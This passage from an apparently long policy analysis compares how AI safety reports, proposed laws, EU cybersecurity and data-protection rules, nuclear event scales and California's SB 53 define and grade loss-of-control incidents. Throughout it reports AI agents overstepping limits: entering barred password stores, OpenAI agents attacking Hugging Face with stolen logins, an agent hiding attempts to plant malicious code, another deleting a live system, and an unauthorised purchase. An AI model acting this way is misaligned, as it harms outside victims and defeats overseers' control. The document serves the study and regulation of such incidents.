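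Pustozerova and colleagues also don't specify how much time before and after an incident the logs should cover. Where the European Union's AI Act requires logs, companies must keep them for at least six months. Anthropic took between six and eight months to find the earliest of its incidents, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have had nothing left to measure.

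## Definitions that turn on regaining control

Two people with the same complete log of an episode could disagree about whether anyone lost control, because definitions of loss of control differ. Some require that control be very hard to regain. Others require only that people could no longer rely on it, and under at least one of these, a system that breaks a single rule is out of control.

A small breach shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the agent that copied a password from its company's password store sets off an alarm after four minutes. An engineer stops it with one command, and the company changes the password that afternoon, before anyone has used it.

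### One small breach, three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the strictest of three prominent definitions. In it, loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The small breach doesn't qualify, because regaining control took one command. It still wouldn't qualify if the agent had also sent the customer database to a stranger and the company faced ruinous claims, because those claims would be a cost of the breach, not of regaining control.

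The review separates loss of control from existing cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. Its assessment in February 2026 was that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. That was soon out of date, because OpenAI's agents kept up their campaign against Hugging Face for four and a half days in July. The definition would probably still exclude that attack, because the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding machines was laborious but hardly an extreme cost for Hugging Face.

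The 2025 edition used a different phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The choice of phrase can change whether a brief episode counts as loss of control. If the engineer's command fails and it takes an hour to discover that unplugging one server stops the agent, there is no clear path to regaining control during that hour, even though recovery turns out to be easy. That hour could count as a loss of control under the older phrase but not under the newer one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read the older phrase more strictly, as covering only cases where recovery is at least very difficult and costly.

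The European Union's code of practice is harder to apply. The passage that Stix and colleagues quote describes the danger as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The engineer could shut the agent down, but the agent had entered the password store even though the company had barred it from doing so. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on how the quoted phrase is interpreted.

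The first word is "or", which Stix and colleagues take to mean that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. But someone who has lost the ability to read or write has usually lost both, and if the code's "or" works the same way, a working stop command rules out a loss of control. The second word is "reliably". An agent that stays out of the store for 999 days and enters it on the thousandth has obeyed on 99.9% of days, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is reliable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues more broadly that neither the code nor California's Senate Bill 53 has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, the chairs who drafted this part of the code call it a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, so the developers who choose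 to follow it will often be the first to interpret these words.

Stix and colleagues don't think that the code should cover small breaches. A broad reading, they point out, would already include things that happen today. OpenAI's shopping agent Operator, for example, bought something without permission after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Their better argument is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Four minutes in one company's password store had no such impact. However, the code asks developers to assess a risk in advance, and a small event can be evidence of a large risk. A developer making that assessment would want to know about the four minutes. (Separate wording governs which incidents a company must report.)

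The third definition comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. A system meets the definition if it acts against its instructions, departs from its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers any system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

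The small breach satisfies at least two items on this list within seconds, and stopping the agent doesn't change that. A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 also satisfies one of them. The semicolons between the items suggest that the requirement of harm applies only to the last one, though a lawyer might argue that "otherwise" extends it to the whole list. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. A broad list causes few problems for that purpose, but it would be a very poor trigger for penalties.

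The broad usage has precedents outside AI. Stix and colleagues found that loss of control can mean an aircraft deviating from its flight path, or a car turning away from the path its driver intended. A driver who skids for two seconds and then straightens the car has lost and regained control in this sense. Stix and colleagues concluded that such definitions are of limited help, partly because these industries have not had to deal with machines that act as agents. Agency changes what causes the loss, but it doesn't explain why a brief loss of control of an AI system should not count as one.

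### The Apollo scale

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. It has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They divide events into three grades:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain.
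- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The small breach, the shopping agent's purchase, and a coding agent's deletion of a company's production database are all Deviations. Stix and colleagues do not regard Deviations as loss of control, despite the name of the scale.

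The researchers derived the grades from published scenarios. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the three above (using the international report's 2025 wording) and the one in an earlier Singapore Consensus. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, half from existing estimates and half from their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

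The researchers then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This scores 62, because the base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion (9.146) divided by that of 550 trillion (14.740) is 0.62.

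| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 |
| $140 million | 55 |
| $1.4 billion (upper limit of Deviation) | 62 |
| $30 billion (cheapest of the 12 scenarios) | 71 |
| $550 trillion (costliest of the 12) | 100 |

Stix and colleagues derived the $1.4 billion figure by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment for inflation. That assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Its threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment. If an agent did $500 million of damage to a power station, the loss would exceed the infrastructure threshold, but the event would score 59 and count as a Deviation.

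Stix and colleagues also observe that none of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary, and infer that "loss of control" does not refer to smaller events. This inference is weak because the scenarios show what researchers find worth writing about, which may differ from what the term means. People who write detailed scenarios about the dangers of advanced AI choose dramatic ones, and few would describe an AI that had access to a password store for four minutes. Such a scenario fits the Hawley–Blumenthal definition and would have easily passed the second filter, so the filter does not explain its absence.

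### Persistence is not duration

How long an episode lasts doesn't determine how hard it is to interrupt. The message boards used by OpenAI's agents operated for most of 68 days, largely because nobody ordered the agents to stop. *Signals in the Noise* describes an agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage was long for customers, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent resisted anyone. An agent that sends its own weights to a stranger, by contrast, may need only minutes to do something irreversible.

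The Apollo scale has an axis for persistence but does not measure it separately from severity. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so every event has identical scores on the two axes. They reason that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more, and they cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions have larger economic effects.

This evidence supports inferring cost from length, but the scale requires inferring length from cost. In the simplest case, the total cost is the cost per hour multiplied by the number of hours, so a loss of $1.4 billion could come from one hour at $1.4 billion or from 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at $1.4 million per hour. Even the number of hours wouldn't show whether anyone had tried to end the episode sooner.

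Two invented cases show how the scale can make an event look more or less persistent and difficult to contain than it is, depending on its financial damage. A trading agent that loses $5 billion in three minutes and then obeys a stop command scores 66 on both axes. That makes it a Bounded loss of control, which is supposedly difficult to contain. A self-copying program that survives every attempt to remove it for five years but causes only $200,000 of damage scores 36 on both and counts as a Deviation, which is supposedly easy to contain.

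Stix and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that published scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, and that they consider the two costs nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. They also say that none of their boundaries is exact. In their online summary, they describe the grades as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and meant to give policymakers a shared vocabulary.

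The near-equivalence is plausible for pandemics and wars, where great cost and difficulty of containment usually go together, but much less plausible for a brief breach. A second axis that always repeats the first adds no information, even if the boundaries are approximate. Approximate boundaries only answer the objection that an event scoring 61 differs little from one scoring 63. The researchers invite better methods, but the two alternatives they mention, based on effects on health and on wellbeing, seem better suited to measuring severity than persistence.

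A separate measure of persistence could exclude harm and use recovery time, the number of failed stop commands, or the cost of stopping the system. The trading agent would then score high on severity and close to zero on persistence, and the self-copying program would show the opposite pattern. All three measures depend on a record of attempts to stop the system, which few logs contain.

Cost is also hard to use to classify an incident while it is happening. An agent that copies a customer database may have caused no damage an hour later but enormous damage a year later. Stix and colleagues recognise that control can be lost before the harm appears, which makes the moment of loss difficult to identify.

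### Warning levels and recovery plans

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the evidence rather than the damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (skilful pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend) and gradual drift in behaviour. They then define six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

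| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | no warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | a consistent pattern across several real incidents, two or more signs together, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or active undermining of safety mechanisms |
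| 5 | control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

None of the criteria mentions how long an incident lasts. The small four-minute breach would be at Level 2 because it happened in real use, and would be at Level 1 if it had happened in a closed test. Either way, it is a warning of a possible loss of control and not yet an example of one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) assigned Level 2 to the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's first three incidents and the UK AI Security Institute's tests. It did so because the agents had reached real systems and all the incidents shared one sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. This meets the criteria for Level 2 but doesn't rule out a higher level. The same analysis identified two signs in the Hugging Face case, which is enough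 for Level 3. It found three in the UK institute's most serious case, where an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, and three signs in one case is a criterion for Level 4.

It isn't clear whether an incident must meet all the Level 4 criteria or only some. The UK case involved concealment, but the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and such incidents were not widespread. Level 3 seems to fit better because meeting any one of its criteria appears to be enough.

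In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the schema, says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can reverse the situation. This test can give a different result from counting signs, as the UK case shows. The case had the three signs of Level 4, but staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. By Verma's test, it belongs no higher than Level 3, because people could still intervene.

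Gruetzemacher excludes such incidents. He adopts the international report's 2026 definition because it limits his subject to catastrophes, which he divides by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The extremely costly cases need a plan for containment and recovery. A response plan would be useless in the impossible cases, so he recommends making infrastructure more robust beforehand, for example with physical shutdown controls that no software can override. With such preparation, regaining control can become extremely costly rather than impossible.

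He divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system deliberately works against its controllers, and accidental ones, such as several systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Adversarial cases call for measures that responders can escalate as the system adapts. For accidental cases, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock exchange trading. He sorts both kinds of measure into three classes, from isolating particular systems (Class 0) to shutting down power supplies (Class 2).

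His definition excludes the small breach, although Class 0 includes the tools that would deal with it, such as automatic kill switches and sandboxes. How hard it is to regain control also depends on the defenders. If two companies run identical agents and only one has a kill switch, that company might stop the misbehaviour in four minutes, while the same misbehaviour could become a disaster at the other. A definition based on how hard it is to recover would record a loss of control only at the company without the kill switch. That is sensible for planning emergency responses, but it is little help in identifying which agents are dangerous.

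### Crying wolf or arriving too late

The frameworks place the small breach very differently, and also differ in how soon anyone could decide.

| Framework | Where the small breach falls | When one could tell |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | not a loss of control | once people know what recovery will take |
| EU code, read literally | debatable | after enough cases to judge reliability |
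| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | loss of control | at the first broken rule |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, so not a loss of control | once someone can estimate the total cost |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 2, a warning sign | after comparing it with other incidents |
| Gruetzemacher | outside the framework | once people know what recovery will take |

Stix and colleagues worry both about overreacting to minor failures and about preparing too little for serious crises. The bill's broad list makes overreaction more likely. If officials announced a loss of control whenever an agent bought something without permission, people would soon stop listening. False alarms also take up staff time. Uuk and colleagues warn that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from more immediate, easily measured harms, but they think even weak evidence justifies continued monitoring of the abilities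 that could lead to a loss of control. Public bodies already set different priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its US counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The opposite worry is that under a strict definition, people will recognise a loss of control only when they can no longer do much about it, because it is hard to establish that recovery is extremely costly until it has gone badly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that AI systems act faster than people respond, so at the highest warning levels people may have too little time between detecting a problem and having to contain it.

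A strict definition also leaves researchers without cases to learn from. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, could not check its detection methods against real losses of control because nobody had confirmed one. It argued for building a monitoring system anyway, since the alternative to acting now was "arriving too late". If only catastrophes count, researchers cannot confirm a case until a catastrophe has happened. Stix and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse.

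Counting brief breaches would miss some losses of control that are discovered late. In the think tank's interview, Tkeshelashvili says the most dangerous scenario is losing control so gradually that nobody notices in time. A company that slowly stops checking its agents' work may never have a breach, because it keeps expanding what they are allowed to do. The case for taking brief episodes seriously is therefore strongest when agents break clear limits.

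For those agents, investigating false alarms may be affordable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each investigation costs $20,000 and that one contained breach in 500 is an early sign of a $1.4 billion loss. Finding each real warning would then cost $10 million, which is worth paying if the warning has even a 1% chance of preventing the loss. The effect on credibility is harder to estimate, but it depends mainly on what officials say in public. An agency could investigate all 500 breaches without announcing a loss of control, but it would not hear about them all if companies had to report only a "loss of control" in the strict sense.

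## How cybersecurity, data-protection and nuclear rules treat short incidents

Regulators in other fields have already had to decide whether short incidents count. Most define an incident broadly, with no minimum length, and require organisations to report only some of those that qualify. The rules that do set a minimum length, in hours or minutes, nearly always apply to outages.

### Definitions without a minimum time

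The US federal definition of an incident is one of the broadest. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014, defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a computer system without lawful authority. A violation of a security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. If the company with the password store were a federal agency, its agent's four-minute visit would have been an incident from the first second. The Act leaves reporting requirements to separate directives from the Department of Homeland Security.

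The definition works less well for an agent than for an employee. An agent may take thousands of actions in one run, so an agency that logged every small breach of policy could have a very long list. The second half of the definition also assumes that a policy exists. For example, a policy written for people probably wouldn't have forbidden the first note on the OpenAI agents' message board.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, but it sets no minimum duration for a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, divides breaches into three types in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023): seeing data without permission, altering it without permission, and losing access to it. A temporary loss of access counts as a breach unless planned maintenance caused it, and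 the organisation must record the breach.

The organisation must also notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, however short the breach was, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The guidelines contrast a hospital that briefly loses access to critical patient data, and may have to cancel operations, with a media company that can't send its newsletter for several hours. The hospital's outage puts people at risk even though it may be much shorter.

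The GDPR's main gap for incidents involving AI agents is that it covers only personal data. The agents that entered Hugging Face copied source code and login tokens, which aren't necessarily personal data. The copied password in the earlier example isn't personal data, although the customer records it unlocks are. If nobody used the password, the company had a security incident but arguably no personal data breach. To find out whether anyone did, the engineer would have to check every login to the database for the whole month.

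### Thresholds in hours and minutes

Financial firms in the EU come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) lays down when an incident at such a firm is "major", which means that the firm must report it. The incident must affect a critical service, such as one that requires a financial licence, and it must normally meet at least two of these thresholds:

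| Criterion | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | any of several effects, including media coverage |
| Length | an incident of over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Geography | effects in two or more EU countries |
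| Data | a loss that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | over €100,000 |

A long outage therefore does not make an incident major by itself. If a bank's payment system is down for three hours, the incident must also meet another condition, such as costing the bank over €100,000.

If somebody gains malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems and may have caused data losses, the incident counts as major without having to meet a second threshold. The access doesn't have to last for a minimum time, and the firm doesn't have to show that any data were lost.

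DORA's 24-hour threshold is easier to reach than it looks because of how duration is measured. The firm counts from when the incident occurs until it is resolved. If it can't tell when the incident began, it counts from detection, but it must use an earlier start if its logs reveal one. Suppose the company with the password store is a bank. If the incident was resolved only when the old password stopped working, it lasted 31 days rather than four minutes, despite the agent's quick return to its ordinary work. The incident would still have to meet a second threshold.

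A second set of rules covers digital services, under an EU cybersecurity directive known as NIS2. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents are "significant" and so need reporting. Its thresholds for outages are shorter than DORA's, and meeting one of them is enough:

| Service | Complete outage | Partial outage or slowdown |
|---|---|---|
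| Domain name (DNS) services, which turn web addresses into numerical ones | over 30 minutes | average response slower than 10 seconds for over 1 hour |
| Registries of top-level domains such as .de | any length | average response slower than 10 seconds for over 1 hour |
| Cloud, content delivery and managed services | over 30 minutes | over 1 hour, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Data centres | any length | over 1 hour |
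| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | any length, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million | any length, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Trust services, such as electronic signatures | over 20 minutes | any length, for more than 1% of EU users or 200,000 |

Where the table gives both a percentage and a number of users, the smaller one applies. Planned maintenance doesn't count.

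Other NIS2 criteria don't depend on how long an incident lasts. For example, an incident at any of these services is significant if it causes, or could cause, a death or the theft of the provider's trade secrets. Suspected malicious access is significant if it could cause severe disruption. The European Commission gives the example of an attacker who establishes a presence in a provider's systems to disrupt its services later.

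### Outages and lost secrets

This pattern exists because the harm from an outage grows with time, whereas a secret can be lost at once. A regulator can ignore the first few minutes of an outage because little harm has occurred by then. If a cloud service fails for four minutes, its customers lose about four minutes of work, but an agent that copies a password has done most of the damage by the time it closes the file.

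The explanation fits the two EU regulations fairly well. Neither requires unauthorised access to last a minimum time before it counts. DORA's 24-hour threshold can apply to an intrusion, but only as an additional way for the incident to qualify. The GDPR guidelines describe a ransomware case that involves both kinds of harm. The organisation restores its locked data from a backup, which ends the loss of access, but the intruder may also have read the data, and restoring the files doesn't undo that.

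But the explanation can't account for every outage threshold. Under NIS2, a complete data centre outage of one minute is a significant incident. This may be because so many other services depend on a data centre that even a minute does a lot of harm, but that reason is less convincing for a social network, where the threshold is a number of users rather than minutes. Regulators seem to use length as one convenient sign of harm among several, and to drop it when they have a better one.

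Another reason the European Commission gives for including intrusions in the DORA criteria is that they may have serious consequences "even if the impacts are not immediately known". This is a better reason than speed. It applies even when nothing was taken, because the victim often can't tell that on the first day. An outage is usually easier to judge, since users notice it and the operator can see when the service is back.

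The GDPR sets no fixed time threshold, but the length of an incident still matters. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* describes an EDPB example in which a company hit by ransomware restored its data from electronic backups within a few hours. Its operations didn't suffer, and it didn't have to notify the regulator. The law firm contrasts this with a company that had only paper backups and needed five days. The length of an outage and how badly it is likely to affect people also help determine whether to tell them, according to another firm's summary, RPC's *EDPB guidelines on personal data breach notifications*.

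The clearest exception is the US health-privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which lets an organisation argue that an improper disclosure of health information was not a breach. The rule's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, presumes a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

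Under the HIPAA rule, a record can be disclosed by mistake without counting as compromised. If a clinic emails a record to the wrong doctor, who deletes it unread, the clinic has a good case that the record was not compromised. Showing that the mistake lasted only four minutes is not enough, because a short exposure helps the clinic only if it meant that nobody read the record.

These four factors are hard to apply to an AI agent. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read one person's personal information in January, possibly no human saw it until months later. Anthropic could presumably delete its copies and show from the transcript exactly what the agent had read, which a human intruder would not do. That would be strong evidence of mitigation. The same steps would be much weaker evidence for OpenAI's agents, which shared stolen logins with one another and stored files on an outside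 account. An assessment of an agent's breach therefore has to cover where the information went next as well as who saw it first.

### Malice and the duty to report

Both EU regulations treat malicious access as a special case, but neither explains what "malicious" means when nobody intended the attack. No one at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.7 acted on the assumption that the company it attacked had agreed to take part in the exercise. A lawyer could argue that such intrusions were accidents, even if they looked like crimes to the victims.

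NIS2 handles unknown intruders better than DORA because it requires only that the access be "suspectedly malicious". A company that finds an unknown intruder using stolen passwords has good reason to suspect malice, and can report the intrusion before it knows who or what was responsible. DORA's criteria lack the word "suspectedly". If a bank learned that its intruder was a misdirected agent, the incident might lose its special status and have to meet two ordinary thresholds, one of which could be the 24-hour threshold, even though the bank's exposure would be the same. A rule written for agents should probably refer to unauthorised access and leave out malice.

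The trade-secrets criterion in NIS2 doesn't mention motive. If Hugging Face's source code qualified as a trade secret and the company were a provider covered by the regulation, copying the code would be enough to meet it.

A larger difficulty is that these rules don't require an AI developer to report simply because its agent got into somebody else's computers. DORA and NIS2 place the duty on the organisation whose own services or systems were affected, and the GDPR places it on whoever is responsible for the personal data. This makes sense for human intruders, who can't be expected to report themselves. But when the intruder is an AI agent being tested, the developer may have a complete record of the intrusion while the victim doesn't know about it, as happened in some of Anthropic's tests.

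A victim that doesn't know can't be late. Under NIS2 the deadlines start only when the provider is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred, and the EDPB applies a similar test. Both allow for the possibility that the news comes from outside, in which case the organisation must investigate promptly. By telling the victim, a developer can therefore set these older rules in motion, but they don't oblige it to do so. (California and the EU have separate reporting duties for AI developers.)

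### Adding up small incidents

A minimum threshold creates a loophole for an organisation that repeatedly has the same small problem. DORA and NIS2 both address this by treating some repeated incidents as one. The incidents must have occurred at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. The two regimes differ in what the organisation may add together.

Suppose an agent maintains a bank's payment system but isn't allowed to restart it. On 3 March, a faulty permission lets it do so anyway, and payments stop for 80 minutes. The bank fixes the outage but overlooks the permission, and the same thing happens on 9 June. Each outage costs €60,000, and neither meets any other threshold.

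| | 3 March | 9 June | Together | DORA threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 160 minutes | over 120 minutes |
| Cost | €60,000 | €60,000 | €120,000 | over €100,000 |

Neither outage is major by itself, but together they exceed two thresholds, so the bank has one major incident to report. This assumes that the bank should add the minutes as well as the euros. DORA requires the incidents to meet the criteria "collectively" but doesn't specify how to combine them. If the bank could add only the costs, the two outages would meet just one threshold and it wouldn't have to report them.

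NIS2 adds up only the financial losses from separate incidents, not their durations. Together, the incidents are significant only if the combined loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Two complete 20-minute outages at a cloud provider therefore don't meet the 30-minute threshold, even though they total 40 minutes. If each outage cost the provider €60,000, the pair would be significant only if its annual turnover were below €2.4 million.

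Trust service providers must also report when a service is unavailable for a total of more than an hour in a calendar week, whatever the causes. Four 16-minute outages in one week would qualify, although each is below the 20-minute threshold. If two fell on Sunday and two on Monday, they wouldn't qualify, because they would belong to different weeks.

All these rules work for harm that accumulates, but they do little for brief breaches by agents. Suppose the agent in the password example had visited the store twice, for four minutes each time, and the company had changed the password the same afternoon each time. The visits would total eight minutes and cost almost nothing. But the second visit would matter, because it would show that the company hadn't fixed the fault. The European Commission explains that recurring incidents can reveal weaknesses in a firm's procedures, but its test still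 depends on the total damage.

It's also unclear what would count as the "same root cause" for an agent. The root cause of the incidents in Irregular's tests could be the open internet connection they had in common, but it could equally be each model's tendency to keep attacking. In the second case, Anthropic's incidents and Google's might have different causes. A company would be tempted to choose whichever description made its incidents count as separate.

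Another problem arises if each organisation adds up only its own incidents. Google's Gemini entered three companies' websites in one test, and each company had a single intrusion to count. Only Google and Irregular could see all three. For agents, the developer or the tester therefore has to do the adding, and should count breaches as well as losses. Late discovery needn't prevent this, because the six months in both EU rules run between the dates the incidents occurred. A company could still connect two breaches from January and April that it found in August.

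### Rating by the barriers that remained

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990, to rate events, including those in which nothing escaped. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, describes the scale on its page *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* as a tool for informing the public promptly and in consistent terms.

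Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody, so a scale that measured only actual harm would put them all at Level 0. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2009) therefore also rates how close an event came to an accident, based on what else would have had to fail.

For reactors that have been shut down and for many other nuclear facilities, the person rating the event starts with the worst accident that could happen if every safety measure failed. The next step is to count the independent safety layers that were still working. A layer may be a physical barrier, an automatic system or a reliable procedure, and should fail no more than about once in every hundred times it is needed. The rating then comes from a table:

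| Safety layers remaining | Worst accident at Levels 5–7 | Worst accident at Levels 3–4 | Worst accident at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An event without actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3, a "serious incident". This cap is a good safeguard against overstating events, since officials can take a near miss seriously without calling it an accident. The rating can rise by one level if the event exposed poor procedures, a poor safety culture or a common cause behind several failures. It can also rise if the event repeats an earlier one that the operator failed to learn from.

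The length of an episode plays only a small part in its rating. If a safety layer was out of action for a couple of hours and engineers normally test it once a month, the rating may go down, but a short gap doesn't guarantee this. One of the IAEA manual's examples uses a related method for reactors in operation. Ice blocked a power station's water intake, and one reactor ran without any of its essential on-site power supplies from 09:33 to 10:35. The external grid kept working during that hour, and nothing happened. The IAEA still puts the event at Level 3, because losing the grid was quite likely in such weather. The grid connection did fail at 11:43, when two of the four on-site generators were running again.

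The same reasoning can extend to the password store. Suppose the database accepts logins only from inside the company's network, and an alarm alerts staff to unusually large downloads. After the agent copies the password, two layers remain. If the worst possible outcome is in the middle column, the event is Level 1. If nobody is on duty to answer the alarm, only one layer remains and the event rises to Level 2. The visit's four-minute length matters little in either case.

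The IAEA counts surveillance as a safety layer only if someone can act on it, and a radiation alarm only if staff "can and will respond appropriately and quickly enough". By that standard, OpenAI's monitoring was not a working layer on 27 June, when staff looked into an alarm but let the test continue. The agents already had a route to the internet, so almost the only barriers left were the defences of any outsiders they might reach. A severity rating based on the remaining barriers would have been high well before the attack on Hugging Face.

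The nuclear comparison is weakest where it assumes that barriers fail by chance. INES isn't meant for security incidents or deliberate attacks. Two independent layers that each fail once in a hundred times will both fail about once in 10,000, but that figure is for a single attempt, and an agent may keep trying. If it gets 100 independent attempts at each layer, it has a 63% chance of passing the first and a 40% chance of passing both. It may also find something that opens both layers at once, such as an administrator's password. Layers should count as one if the same stolen login defeats them, even if they look separate on a diagram.

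Treating short gaps as less serious has the same weakness. It is reasonable for a power station because bad weather occurs independently of generator failures, so a two-hour gap is much less dangerous than a month-long one. But an agent may be looking for such a gap, and at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, it could take more than 300 actions in two hours.

Nuclear engineers can also put an upper limit on the worst case, because they know how much radioactive material a facility holds. This is much harder for an agent that can acquire new logins and computing power. A developer using such a table would have to estimate the worst case from what the agent could reach and what it had done in tests, then revise the estimate whenever the agent gained access to something new. The IAEA's practice of issuing a provisional rating and later a final one would suit this well.

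## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Most cybersecurity and data-protection rules make the victim responsible for reporting an intrusion. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define this term identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

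### Four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or exfiltrating them, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
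4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft, or evade the control of its developer or user.

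The definition doesn't mention how long an incident lasts. If a developer loses control of a model for two seconds and somebody breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report it. OpenAI's agents ran their message boards for most of 68 days without causing anything the first three categories cover. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but the injury requirement will usually settle a case without anyone having to interpret the phrase.

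Bodily injury is a poor test for software agents. In the incidents of 2026, agents took passwords, source code and chat histories, but nobody was physically hurt. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe costing over $1 billion. If an agent sent its own weights to a stranger, the incident would also fall outside the first category unless somebody was later injured, even though nobody could get the weights back.

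### How the harm requirement got into the law

The draft of July 2025 was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California's lower house, sets out its wording:

| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | any unauthorised access, change or exfiltration | only if it results in death or bodily injury |
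| Catastrophic harm | over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | over 50 people, or over $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Loss of control | causing death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | causing death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | the same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

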